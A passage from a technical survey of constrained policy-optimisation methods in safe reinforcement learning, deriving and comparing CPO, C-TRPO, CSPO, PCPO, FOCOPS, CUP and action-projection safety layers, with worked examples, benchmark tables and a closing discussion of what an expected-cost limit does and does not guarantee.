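Achiam and colleagues bounded the error of this estimate in three steps.

1. Let $\epsilon=\max_s\left|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]\right|$. Swapping one state distribution for the other changes the average by at most $\epsilon$ times the total difference between them, $\sum_s|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)|$.
2. That difference is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between the policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one different action can lead the agent through different states for the rest of the episode.
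3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. This turns the bound into one on KL divergence, which a trust region controls.

Together these steps give

$$J_C(\pi')\le S_\pi(\pi')+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi',\pi)}$$

The last term accounts for the surrogate's error. A matching inequality bounds the reward from below. Unlike the bound behind TRPO, this bound uses the average divergence, so it applies to the algorithm used in practice.

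This bound assumes the same transition kernel for both policies, so it limits how much a change of policy can affect the cost but does not cover a change in the environment.

### The constrained trust-region problem

A very cautious learner could keep the whole right-hand side at or below $d$ and subtract a similar error term from the reward. Achiam and colleagues show that if this learner starts from a feasible policy, it never breaks the limit and its return never falls. An allowed update always exists, because the policy can stay as it is. But the steps would be tiny when $\gamma$ is close to 1, as with TRPO's original penalty.

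CPO drops the error terms and caps the divergence instead. Its update maximises the same reward objective as TRPO's, within the same trust region $\bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$, and adds one condition for each cost:

$$S_{\pi_k}(\pi)\le d$$

### How far above the limit a policy can go

Since the surrogate is at most $d$ and the divergence at most $\delta$, the bound on cost becomes

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

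With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the excess can reach about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. At $\gamma=0.995$, the value in the original experiments, it can reach about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$.

Suppose the agent takes one action from the new policy and then follows the old one. The expected future cost changes by an amount that depends on the starting state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest such change, up or down, in any state. The designer cannot choose $\epsilon$, and it is hard to measure because the maximum includes states that the agent has rarely or never visited.

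Suppose the cost is 1 on unsafe steps and 0 otherwise. The discounted total then cannot exceed 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the limit on this total is 25, the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.054. Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound only slowly, since halving the possible excess over the limit requires dividing $\delta$ by four. Reducing that excess to $\epsilon$ would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-9}$.

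Actual violations are usually far smaller than this worst case, but CPO still offers only "near-constraint satisfaction", as Achiam and colleagues put it in their abstract. They also write that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, which is true only of the cautious update with its error terms. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes CPO as bounding the size of the worst violation at each update. The bound assumes exact averages and an exact solution, neither of which is available in practice.

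### The practical algorithm

For small steps, CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear functions of the network parameters $\theta$, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one:

$$\max_\theta\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward objective, $b$ is the gradient of the surrogate cost, $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. The trust region is now an ellipsoid, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through it.

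A network has thousands of parameters, but the dual of this problem has only two unknowns, the cost multiplier $\lambda$ and a multiplier $\mu$ for the trust region:

$$\max_{\mu,\lambda\ge0}\ -\frac{q-2\lambda r+\lambda^2s}{2\mu}+\lambda c-\mu\delta$$

with $q=g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, $r=g^{\top}H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^{\top}H^{-1}b$. The best step is then

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac1\mu H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$$

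If the ordinary TRPO step already meets the cost limit, $\lambda$ is zero and CPO takes that step. When the cost limit and the trust region both restrict the step, the solution is

$$\mu=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{r+\mu c}{s}$$

The multiplier rises with the current excess $c$ and with $r$, which measures how strongly the step towards higher reward would also raise cost.

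One full update runs as follows.

1. The agent runs the current policy and estimates $g$, $b$ and $c$ from the data.
2. The conjugate gradient method computes $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. It works by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$, so the computer never has to store or invert the matrix. The humanoid's policy had about 9,000 parameters, so its $H$ would have had some 81 million entries.
3. CPO checks whether any step in the trust region meets the cost limit. None does if $c>0$ and $c^2/s>2\delta$, in which case CPO proposes a recovery step. Otherwise it solves the dual problem and proposes the step above.
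4. A backtracking line search tries the proposed step, and shortens it until the sample estimates of the original conditions hold.

The line search corrects for the linear and quadratic approximations. It does not run the new policy, so it cannot detect errors from a small sample or from a shift in the states visited. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but more complex to implement.

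### Multipliers computed afresh

The two-action problem shows how CPO differs from a method that learns its multiplier. Let the policy parameter $p$ be the probability of going fast. Then $g=0.6$, $b=0.1$, $c=0.1p-0.05$ and $H=1/(p(1-p))$. Suppose $p=0.4$ and $\delta=0.01$. The trust region allows $p$ to rise by 0.069 and the cost limit allows 0.1, so CPO raises it by 0.069 with $\lambda=0$. From 0.469, the trust region would allow a further 0.071, but the cost limit allows only 0.031. CPO therefore stops at exactly 0.5, and the multiplier for that update is 6, the value at which the expected accident penalty cancels the reward gained by going fast. The Lagrangian learner needed 60 updates to bring its multiplier up to 6 here, and then alternated between always going fast and always going slow.

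CPO needs no starting value or learning rate for the multiplier, and it carries no old multiplier value forward when the agent discovers a new behaviour. However, the example favours CPO because the surrogate cost is exact with a single state and no sampling noise.

Because CPO computes its multiplier from the current batch alone, one unrepresentative batch can distort the update. If the total cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, its average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 6.7. A policy that CPO places exactly at an estimated cost of 25 could easily have a true cost of 30. Achiam and colleagues reduced this problem by using large batches. For the ant, they used 100,000 steps per update, or 200 full episodes, which would reduce the standard error in this example to 2.1.

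Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit partly to such noise. They also note that the constraint affects the update only when the policy is close to the limit. Until then CPO follows the reward, even towards the limit. Systematic errors can do more harm than noise, because a critic that underestimates cost makes unsafe steps look acceptable batch after batch. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore changes the cost advantage in CPO's constraint.

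### The recovery step

A policy may end up so far above the limit that no policy in the trust region meets it. CPO then ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

A line search follows, as usual. In the two-action problem, suppose an error has pushed $p$ up to 0.7. Getting back to 0.5 takes a change of 0.2, but the trust region allows only 0.065 in one step. Two recovery steps bring $p$ to about 0.567, and an ordinary update can then reach 0.5. All the policies before that last update exceed the limit.

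Recovery also makes training less smooth, because the agent pursues reward in one update and ignores it in the next. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for cost limits of zero, avoids this switch. Each of its updates must achieve at least a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses any remaining freedom to raise reward. At $\beta=1$ it reproduces CPO's ordinary updates and recovery steps, and if several recovery steps would reduce cost equally, it chooses the one with the highest reward.

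### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested a point mass, the ant and the humanoid on the circle task. They also tested the point mass and the ant on a task called gather, in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point mass had two apples and eight bombs on its map, with a cost limit of 0.1. The ant had eight of each and a cost limit of 0.2, and it lost 10 in reward if it fell over.

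They compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, the plain Lagrangian method. To isolate the effect of the multiplier, they gave both methods the same trust region and line search. They tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported the results for 0.01, which worked better.

CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task and held it there, following the limit almost exactly for the point mass. The primal-dual method often corrected too much or too little, and its cost for the ant spiked late in training. Starting its multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within the limit, but could substantially reduce the reward. CPO's rewards were no worse overall. The comparison predates PID Lagrangian methods, so it shows an advantage only over a simple multiplier rule.

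The test with fixed penalties included coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. The ant was reckless at 1 and learned nothing useful at 5. CPO found a workable trade-off on the same task without anyone choosing a coefficient.

Part of CPO's success came from a safety margin called cost shaping. For most tasks, Achiam and colleagues constrained a larger cost,

$$C^+(s,a,s')=C(s,a,s')+\Delta(s,a,s')$$

where $\Delta$ is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, 20 for the ant and the humanoid. The agent therefore incurs some cost as it approaches the boundary, before it crosses. Shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors in the true cost. Without it, CPO came close to the limit but did not reliably stay below it. The main comparison used the shaped cost for both methods, except in the point mass's gather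 task, where episodes lasted only 15 steps.

The cost estimates also needed tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, a standard setting of the advantage estimator made the estimated cost gradient much too large, and CPO then took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues solved this by giving less weight to distant future events when estimating cost advantages.

Violations were larger in later tests. In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) ran CPO on seven tasks, each with a single limit. CPO met the limit, or came within 0.1 of it, on four. On two tasks where a robot moves towards a goal, its average costs were 33.3 and 35.1 against a limit of 25, and on a traffic task its average cost was 54.3 against 50. CPO earned more reward than every other method on these three tasks, which suggests some of its reward came from exceeding the limit. However, the averages come from only five runs, and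 their 95% confidence intervals include the limit.

### C-TRPO: a trust region that shrinks towards the limit

Milosevic and colleagues respond to CPO's late reaction with constrained TRPO (C-TRPO). It makes the trust region itself depend on the cost limit:

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)+\beta\,\Psi(x)\le\delta$$

Here $x$ is the predicted change in cost. With $m=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ for the remaining margin, the version in their experiments uses

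$$\Psi(x)=x-(m-x)\log\frac{m}{m-x}$$

and sets $\Psi$ to infinity if $x$ exceeds $m$. A rise in cost uses up more of the trust region when the margin is small. For example, a predicted rise of 1 adds about 0.025 to $\Psi$ when the margin is 20, but 0.31 when it is 2. Changes that leave the cost alone add nothing, so the policy tends to move alongside the limit instead of running into it.

For small steps, the extra term adds $(\beta/m)\,bb^{\top}$ to $H$. C-TRPO can then use the ordinary TRPO update, without CPO's separate cost boundary or dual problem. As $\beta$ approaches zero, its update approaches CPO's.

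With exact costs and infinitely small steps, a sufficiently flexible policy that starts within the limit provably stays there and converges to the best feasible policy. The practical algorithm estimates costs and takes finite steps, so violations remain possible. Its error bound has the same form as CPO's, with $\delta$ replaced by the smaller $\delta-\beta\Psi(x)$. When a violation occurs, C-TRPO uses CPO's recovery step but keeps reducing cost until it falls to 80% of the limit. This margin, called hysteresis, stops the policy from immediately exceeding the limit again.

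Milosevic and colleagues trained both methods for 10 million steps on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. They measured safety during training by cost regret, which adds up each policy's cost above the limit and counts policies within the limit as zero. The usual cost limit in these tasks is 25.

| Task | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
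|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Humanoid velocity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| Hopper velocity | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Racecar circle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point goal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Point push | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| Car button | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

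Compared with CPO, C-TRPO reduced regret by 70% or more for the ant, the half-cheetah and the one-legged hopper, at nearly the same reward. It made little difference on the last three tasks, in which a robot moves among hazards and both methods finished above 25. Milosevic and colleagues classify C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training, but they base this on an average across tasks.

Hysteresis made both C-TRPO and CPO safer, but C-TRPO without it still had less regret than CPO with it, so the reshaped trust region also improves safety on its own. Adding noise to the cost estimates increased C-TRPO's regret, so it still depends on accurate estimates. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea from interior-point optimisation to PPO, but the results so far cover only small simulations with one constraint.

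### CSPO: corrections scaled to the slope of the cost

Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (*CSPO*; Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) combines a learned multiplier with a freshly computed correction. It builds on PPO, so it avoids CPO's calculations with $H$.

Let $h(\theta)$ be the surrogate cost minus the limit. If the policy is above the limit, the shortest step back to the boundary, using a linear approximation, is

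$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{h}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}\,\nabla h$$

and its length is $h/\lVert\nabla h\rVert$. An excess of 10 requires a step of length 2 if the slope $\lVert\nabla h\rVert$ is 5, but only 0.2 if the slope is 50. CPO's recovery step, by contrast, proposes using the full trust region whatever the size of the excess. CSPO adds a penalty whose gradient aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of the shortest step. The cost multiplier in effect becomes

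$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(0,h)}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}$$

The second part takes effect as soon as the policy exceeds the limit and stops when the policy returns within it, while $\lambda$ adapts slowly, as in PPO-Lagrangian. Because the correction is zero for every feasible policy, it leaves the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum unchanged. It does not guarantee that the policy gets back to the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small step reduces the excess only while the excess is above a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$, because below that threshold the reward term may outweigh the correction.

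They tested CSPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the average reward near the end of training for seven of them, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,213 (18.3) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,597 (23.2) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Car button | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.70 (23.4) |
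| Car goal | 26.67 (27.4) | 23.07 (28.3) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| Point button | 7.02 (25.0) | 6.50 (28.9) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| Point goal | 22.58 (26.9) | 19.34 (24.8) | 23.79 (23.7) |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, whereas CPO exceeded it on four of these seven and C-TRPO on three. CSPO generally earned high rewards, but on the half-cheetah it earned 2,008 to C-TRPO's 2,749, at almost the same cost.

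Some of CSPO's advantage may come from the set-up. Belouadah and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.85$ for the running tasks and $\alpha=0.3$ for the navigation tasks, and a rule that adjusts $\alpha$ automatically did not consistently improve the reward. Every method also used only 20,000 steps of data per update, a fifth of the number used for the ant in the original CPO experiments. Small batches particularly hurt a method that recomputes its multiplier from each batch.

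CSPO still broke the limit during training. On the point goal task, it took 3.1 epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) on average to return to the limit after a violation, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the ant, it took 5.2, slightly longer than the 4.6 for APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method. Belouadah and colleagues warn that sparse or abrupt costs can make the estimated slope noisy, which weakens the scaling the method relies on.

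## Projection methods: improving the reward, then returning to the limit

Projection methods split each policy update into two steps. The first raises the reward and ignores the cost, and the second moves to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. CPO instead looks for a single step that satisfies both the trust region and the cost limit, and uses a recovery step when none exists. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) designed *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO) to avoid the need for a separate recovery step.

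### The two steps of PCPO

The first step is an ordinary TRPO update. It produces an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$, which may exceed the limit. The second step is the projection:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_\pi\ D(\pi,\pi_{k+1/2})\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_{\pi_k}(\pi)\le d$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and $S_{\pi_k}$ is the same surrogate cost that CPO uses. For small steps PCPO also makes CPO's approximations, with reward gradient $g$, cost gradient $b$, current excess $c$ and divergence matrix $H$. Both steps then combine into one formula:

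$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\kappa H^{-1}g-\max\left(0,\ \frac{\kappa\,b^{\top}H^{-1}g+c}{b^{\top}L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b,\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}$$

The term $\kappa H^{-1}g$ is the TRPO step, which goes to the edge of the trust region. The numerator is the predicted excess cost after that step, which is the existing excess $c$ plus the rise caused by the step. If the numerator is negative, the TRPO step is kept unchanged. Otherwise the policy moves back along $L^{-1}b$, and the denominator scales the move so that the predicted excess is zero. The matrix $L$ defines the distance that the projection minimises. With $L=I$, the identity matrix, this is ordinary distance between parameters, and with $L=H$ it approximates KL divergence.

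PCPO has no line search. This saves computation, but it also means that nothing checks the proposed step against the original, unapproximated conditions.

### One step in two dimensions

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with $H=I$ and a trust region of radius 1 (so $\delta=0.5$). The reward gradient is $(1,0)$, the cost gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$, and the policy's cost is 0.2 below its limit, so $c=-0.2$.

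1. The reward step moves the parameters by $(1,0)$. The predicted cost rises by 0.6, which is 0.4 more than the slack allows.
2. The projection subtracts $0.4\times(0.6,0.8)$, and the policy ends at $(0.76,-0.32)$, exactly on the predicted limit.

Solving the constrained problem jointly, as CPO does, gives about $(0.90,-0.43)$. This point is also on the limit, but its predicted reward gain is 0.90, compared with 0.76 for PCPO. PCPO's final step is only 0.82 long, so it leaves part of the trust region unused.

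When a policy is exactly at its limit and $H=I$, both methods move along the boundary in the same direction, but PCPO's step is shorter by a factor equal to the sine of the angle between the two gradients. Here that factor is 0.8, but if the gradients were 10 degrees apart, PCPO would move only 17% as far as CPO. PCPO therefore slows down most where reward and cost conflict most directly, as they do for a robot rewarded for speed under a speed limit.

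Decoupling helps when the policy is far above the limit. Suppose the excess is 1.2. No point within radius 1 meets the limit, so CPO makes a recovery step of $(-0.6,-0.8)$, which reduces the predicted reward by 0.6 and still leaves an excess of 0.2. PCPO moves to $(-0.08,-1.44)$, which brings the predicted cost down to the limit and reduces the predicted reward by only 0.08. But this step is 1.44 long and ends outside the trust region, where the estimates of both reward and cost are less reliable.

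With these gradients, CPO's problem becomes infeasible only when the current policy exceeds the constraint limit by more than 1. Yang and colleagues write that it becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the constraint, which is too strong.

### Distance between parameters or between policies

Parameters differ in how strongly they affect behaviour, and $H$ measures this. Projection in KL divergence corrects the policy mainly by changing parameters that alter the action probabilities little per unit of cost removed, whereas projection in parameter distance treats all parameters alike.

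The KL projection depends on a good estimate of $H$, the Fisher information matrix. It can go wrong when $H$ is ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value is many times its smallest. Suppose $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and the estimated cost gradient is again $(0.6,0.8)$. To reduce the cost by 0.4, the KL projection moves the parameters by about $(-0.004,-0.50)$, almost entirely in the second parameter. The parameter-distance projection moves them by $(-0.24,-0.32)$. If the second component of the true gradient is 0.2 and sampling noise inflated the estimate, the KL projection reduces the cost by only 0.10, while the parameter-distance projection reduces it by 0.21.

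Projecting by parameter distance has a different weakness, as it can stop at a policy that could still gain reward at no extra cost. At a constrained optimum on the boundary, the reward gradient $g$ must be a multiple of the cost gradient $b$, since otherwise the policy could gain reward by moving along the boundary. Yang and colleagues show that the KL version stops where this condition holds. The parameter-distance version stops where $H^{-1}g$ is a multiple of $b$, which generally happens at a different policy.

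In their experiments, the parameter-distance version met the constraints better, but its reward fluctuated on three tasks. The KL version raised reward more steadily but met the constraints less well on the larger problems. They attribute this to an ill-conditioned or poorly estimated $H$, and suggest monitoring its singular values during training to choose the projection.

### Bounds on the cost after an update

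If the current policy meets the limit, CPO's worst-case bound also applies to the KL version, so the cost exceeds the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The bound applies because the surrogate cost is linear in the action probabilities, so the policies that meet the surrogate limit form a convex set. Projecting onto a convex set that contains the old policy does not move the new policy further from the old one, and the divergence stays within $\delta$ for small steps. The reward can fall by at most the same expression, with $\epsilon$ computed from reward advantages. Yang and colleagues used $\delta=10^{-4}$. At $\gamma=0.995$, the cost can then exceed the limit by about $560\,\epsilon$, a tenth of the value for CPO's original trust region.

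If the policy starts above the limit, the bound has the same form but $\delta$ becomes

$$\delta+\frac{c^2}{2\,b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$$

The added term is the divergence of the shortest move that cancels the excess $c$, so the guarantee is weaker for policies that exceed the limit by more. In the two-dimensional example, an excess of 1.2 raises $\delta$ from 0.5 to 1.22, which makes the possible violation after the update 1.56 times as large for the same $\epsilon$.

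Both results concern an exact projection over all policies. A neural network can represent only some policies, and these do not generally form a convex set.

### The 3.5-fold claim

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the gather and circle tasks from the CPO experiments, with the point mass and the ant, and on two traffic simulations. In one, the agent controls the traffic lights in a grid of roads and earns reward for throughput, but no light should stay red for more than 7 seconds at a time. In the other, it steers a group of autonomous vehicles through a merge, but human drivers should not have to drive slowly for more than 10 seconds. The cost limit in both traffic tasks was zero.

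In the reported results, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation across the tasks than the best existing methods and around 15% more reward. With the point mass, at equal reward, CPO accumulated 66 times as much violation as PCPO on the circle task and 15 times as much on the gather task.

The experimental set-up probably explains part of this. All the methods used the same trust region, which was a hundred times smaller than in the original CPO experiments. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so each step was about ten times shorter, whereas PCPO's projection removes the whole predicted excess at once. The comparison also left out cost shaping, the safety margin that had helped CPO stay below its limit.

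Later comparisons did not repeat the result. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that PCPO did not consistently outperform CPO. When Belouadah and colleagues ran both in 2026, PCPO earned 43% less reward than CPO on the ant, at nearly the same cost, and 24% less on the humanoid, where both methods were well within the limit. One would expect PCPO's shortened steps to lower its reward on velocity tasks, but the experiments did not isolate their effect.

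### FOCOPS: projecting an ideal policy onto a network

First order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS), by Zhang and colleagues, uses projection for a different purpose. It first solves CPO's constrained trust-region problem over all possible policies, including those that no network can represent. Over this larger set the problem is convex, and from a feasible policy its solution is

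$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\lambda A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the cost multiplier, $\mu$ is the multiplier for the trust region, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action becomes more likely if its reward advantage outweighs its penalised cost advantage, and a larger $\mu$ makes the change smaller. In the problem with the actions "fast" and "slow", setting $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=1.5$ raises the probability of going fast from 0.4 to 0.499. At $\lambda=6$ the exponents for the two actions are equal, so the policy doesn't change.

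The second step trains the network to be as close as possible to $\pi^*$ in KL divergence. In each state,

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi^*)=D_{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_k)-\frac1\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A^{\pi_k}-\lambda A_C^{\pi_k}\right]+\log Z(s)$$

The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so ordinary gradient steps are enough and the algorithm never needs $H$.

Finding the exact multipliers requires $Z(s)$, which is impractical to compute when there are many states and actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix $\mu$ and adjust $\lambda$ with the usual Lagrangian rule. A fixed $\mu$ doesn't guarantee a step of the right size. For example, the move from 0.4 to 0.499 has a divergence of 0.020, twice a trust-region limit of 0.01. To compensate, the algorithm ignores sampled states where the divergence exceeds $\delta$ and ends the update when the average divergence exceeds $\delta$.

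After these shortcuts, FOCOPS is close to a Lagrangian method with a KL penalty. Its worst-case bound, the same as CPO's, applies to the ideal policy $\pi^*$, not to the network that approximates it.

FOCOPS nevertheless performed well in the original tests. It earned the most reward on five of six velocity tasks, and its average cost was never more than about 3% above the limit. On the ant's circle task, it earned a reward of 966 at a cost of 49.9, against a limit of 50, while the next best method, PPO-Lagrangian, earned 637. It was also fairly insensitive to its settings. Values of $\mu$ other than the best, 1.5, reduced performance by 7.4% on average.

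Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found much less stable behaviour. With a cost limit of 25, the trained FOCOPS policies had average costs of 84 for a point robot and 92 for a car on circle tasks. They point out that FOCOPS has no effective way to recover when the policy is infeasible. The rising multiplier provides some correction, and Zhang and colleagues saw it bring the cost of a swimming robot that started above its limit back to roughly the limit. But the correction builds up over several updates, so it is delayed, as in other Lagrangian methods.

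### CUP: projection without linear approximations

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (CUP), kept PCPO's two steps but dropped its linear and quadratic approximations. They object that nobody had bounded the error these approximations introduce, and that calculations with $H^{-1}$ require a lot of computation for large networks.

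CUP's first step maximises the estimated reward advantage minus a penalty, $\alpha_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k,\pi)}$, for moving away from the old policy. The second finds the policy closest to the result under the condition

$$S_{\pi_k}(\pi)+\beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k,\pi)}\le d$$

The extra term leaves a margin for errors in the surrogate cost. CPO drops this kind of margin to avoid tiny steps. CUP approximates the projection with gradient steps on the policy and on a multiplier. Like FOCOPS, it adapts the multiplier over many updates.

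The theory covers generalised advantage estimation, the standard way of estimating advantages, which gives less weight to prediction errors further in the future. However, CUP's bound on the cost contains a factor that grows with the number of states unless the estimator ignores all later errors. The bound is therefore uninformative for a robot with continuous positions and velocities, which has infinitely many states.

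The table gives rewards from the CUP experiments, with costs in brackets. Each figure is an average over ten seeds and the last 500 iterations.

| Task | Limit | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 103 | 1,030 (120.8) | 91 (174.8) | 1,663 (101.3) | 1,744 (99.1) |
| Hopper velocity | 83 | 876 (76.6) | 215 (36.6) | 1,688 (102.3) | 2,026 (80.0) |
| Swimmer velocity | 24.5 | 18.8 (42.1) | 37.7 (74.4) | 28.2 (26.5) | 33.4 (23.3) |
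| Humanoid velocity | 20 | 327 (26.1) | 962 (48.7) | 543 (20.0) | 1,067 (19.9) |
| Humanoid circle | 50 | 238 (43.6) | 525 (50.8) | 713 (47.7) | 769 (48.2) |

CUP was within the limit on every task, but PCPO exceeded it on four of the five, by a wide margin on three. PCPO's violations are hard to reconcile with the complaint by Sun and colleagues that projection methods are often too conservative, although the hopper result fits it.

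Such rankings depend heavily on the implementation. FOCOPS earned a reward of 4,530 on the velocity-limited humanoid in its original experiments but only 543 here, with almost the same limit. CUP did not fully match its earlier results either. In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, its average cost exceeded the limit of 25, reaching 26.6 on the ant and 30.1 on a button-pressing task.

### Projecting an action at run time

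PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP project policies only during training. After that, the agent runs a fixed network, with no projection step to correct it when a gust of wind or an adversary pushes the robot towards danger. Action projection, by contrast, replaces each unsafe action with a nearby safe one, and it can continue to do so in deployment.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) built both kinds in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. They use a Lyapunov function as a cost budget, which turns the limit on total cost into a condition on each state. The cost in the current state plus the discounted expected budget in the next state may not exceed the current budget, and the starting budget may not exceed $d$. A policy that meets these conditions also meets the overall limit.

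Their first method projects the policy parameters, and without its line search CPO is a special case. Their second adds a safety layer to the policy network. If the network proposes action $u$, the layer outputs

$$a=u-\max\left(0,\ \frac{w^{\top}(u-a_B)-\varepsilon}{w^{\top}w}\right)w$$

where $a_B$ is the action of an earlier feasible policy, $w$ is the gradient of predicted future cost with respect to the action, and $\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)(d-J_C(\pi_B))$ is the slack that this earlier policy, $\pi_B$, leaves for each step. The geometry is the same as PCPO's. With $u=(1,0)$, $a_B=(0,0)$, $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the layer outputs $(0.76,-0.32)$, but these numbers are now an action, such as a pair of motor commands, and no longer a change in the network.

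In many of the simulations, action projection learned faster and violated the constraint less than parameter projection. Chow and colleagues then moved a navigation policy with a safety layer from simulation to a real wheeled robot. The robot travelled 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors, avoided people walking about, and stopped several times when it found no clear path. It also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. The result is encouraging, but the test had no comparison policy, and every method still violated the constraint at the end of simulated training for this task.

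Action projection can also make learning harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) analyses action aliasing, in which several unsafe actions map to the same safe one. In the example above, the layer turns both $(1,0)$ and $(1.6,0.8)$ into $(0.76,-0.32)$. Both proposals lead to the same outcome, so the network can't learn from the reward to prefer the one closer to safety. A penalty in the training objective can restore some of the missing information.

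The closest safe action may not be the best one, either. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) points out that the usual Euclidean projection ignores the effect on long-term performance. Choosing the safe action with the highest $Q$ value would account for this effect, but that is generally a non-convex problem and hard to solve at every step. As a compromise, the paper proposes weighting the distance differently in each state, much as PCPO's matrix $L$ weights the distance between parameters.

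A learned safety layer responds to the robot's current state, which a projection made during training cannot do. But its correction is only as accurate as $w$, which comes from a cost critic trained in the nominal environment. If the floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the critic may rate a dangerous action as safe, and the layer will leave that action unchanged.

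## What a limit on expected cost guarantees in an unchanged environment

Lagrangian methods, CPO and projection methods are all designed to satisfy the same condition, $J_C(\pi)\le d$. Even if the final policy meets this limit exactly and the environment doesn't change, the policy may still cause small accidents in every episode or a disaster in a few, because the condition restricts only the average cost.

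### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit is the usual benchmark value of 25 per episode. Under policy A, a robot strays over a boundary for 25 steps in every episode. Under policy B, the robot completes 97.5% of its episodes with no unsafe steps, but in the other 2.5% it falls into a hazard at the start and stays there for all 1,000 steps. Both policies have an expected cost of 25, so a constraint on $J_C$ alone does not distinguish between them.

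Which policy is worse depends on what the cost represents. *SB-TRPO* describes limits on expected cost as acceptable for quantities such as battery use or wear, where a little more or less in one episode hardly matters, but unsuitable where any cost means a catastrophe. If a single unsafe step can injure someone, policy A endangers people in every episode and policy B in one episode out of 40.

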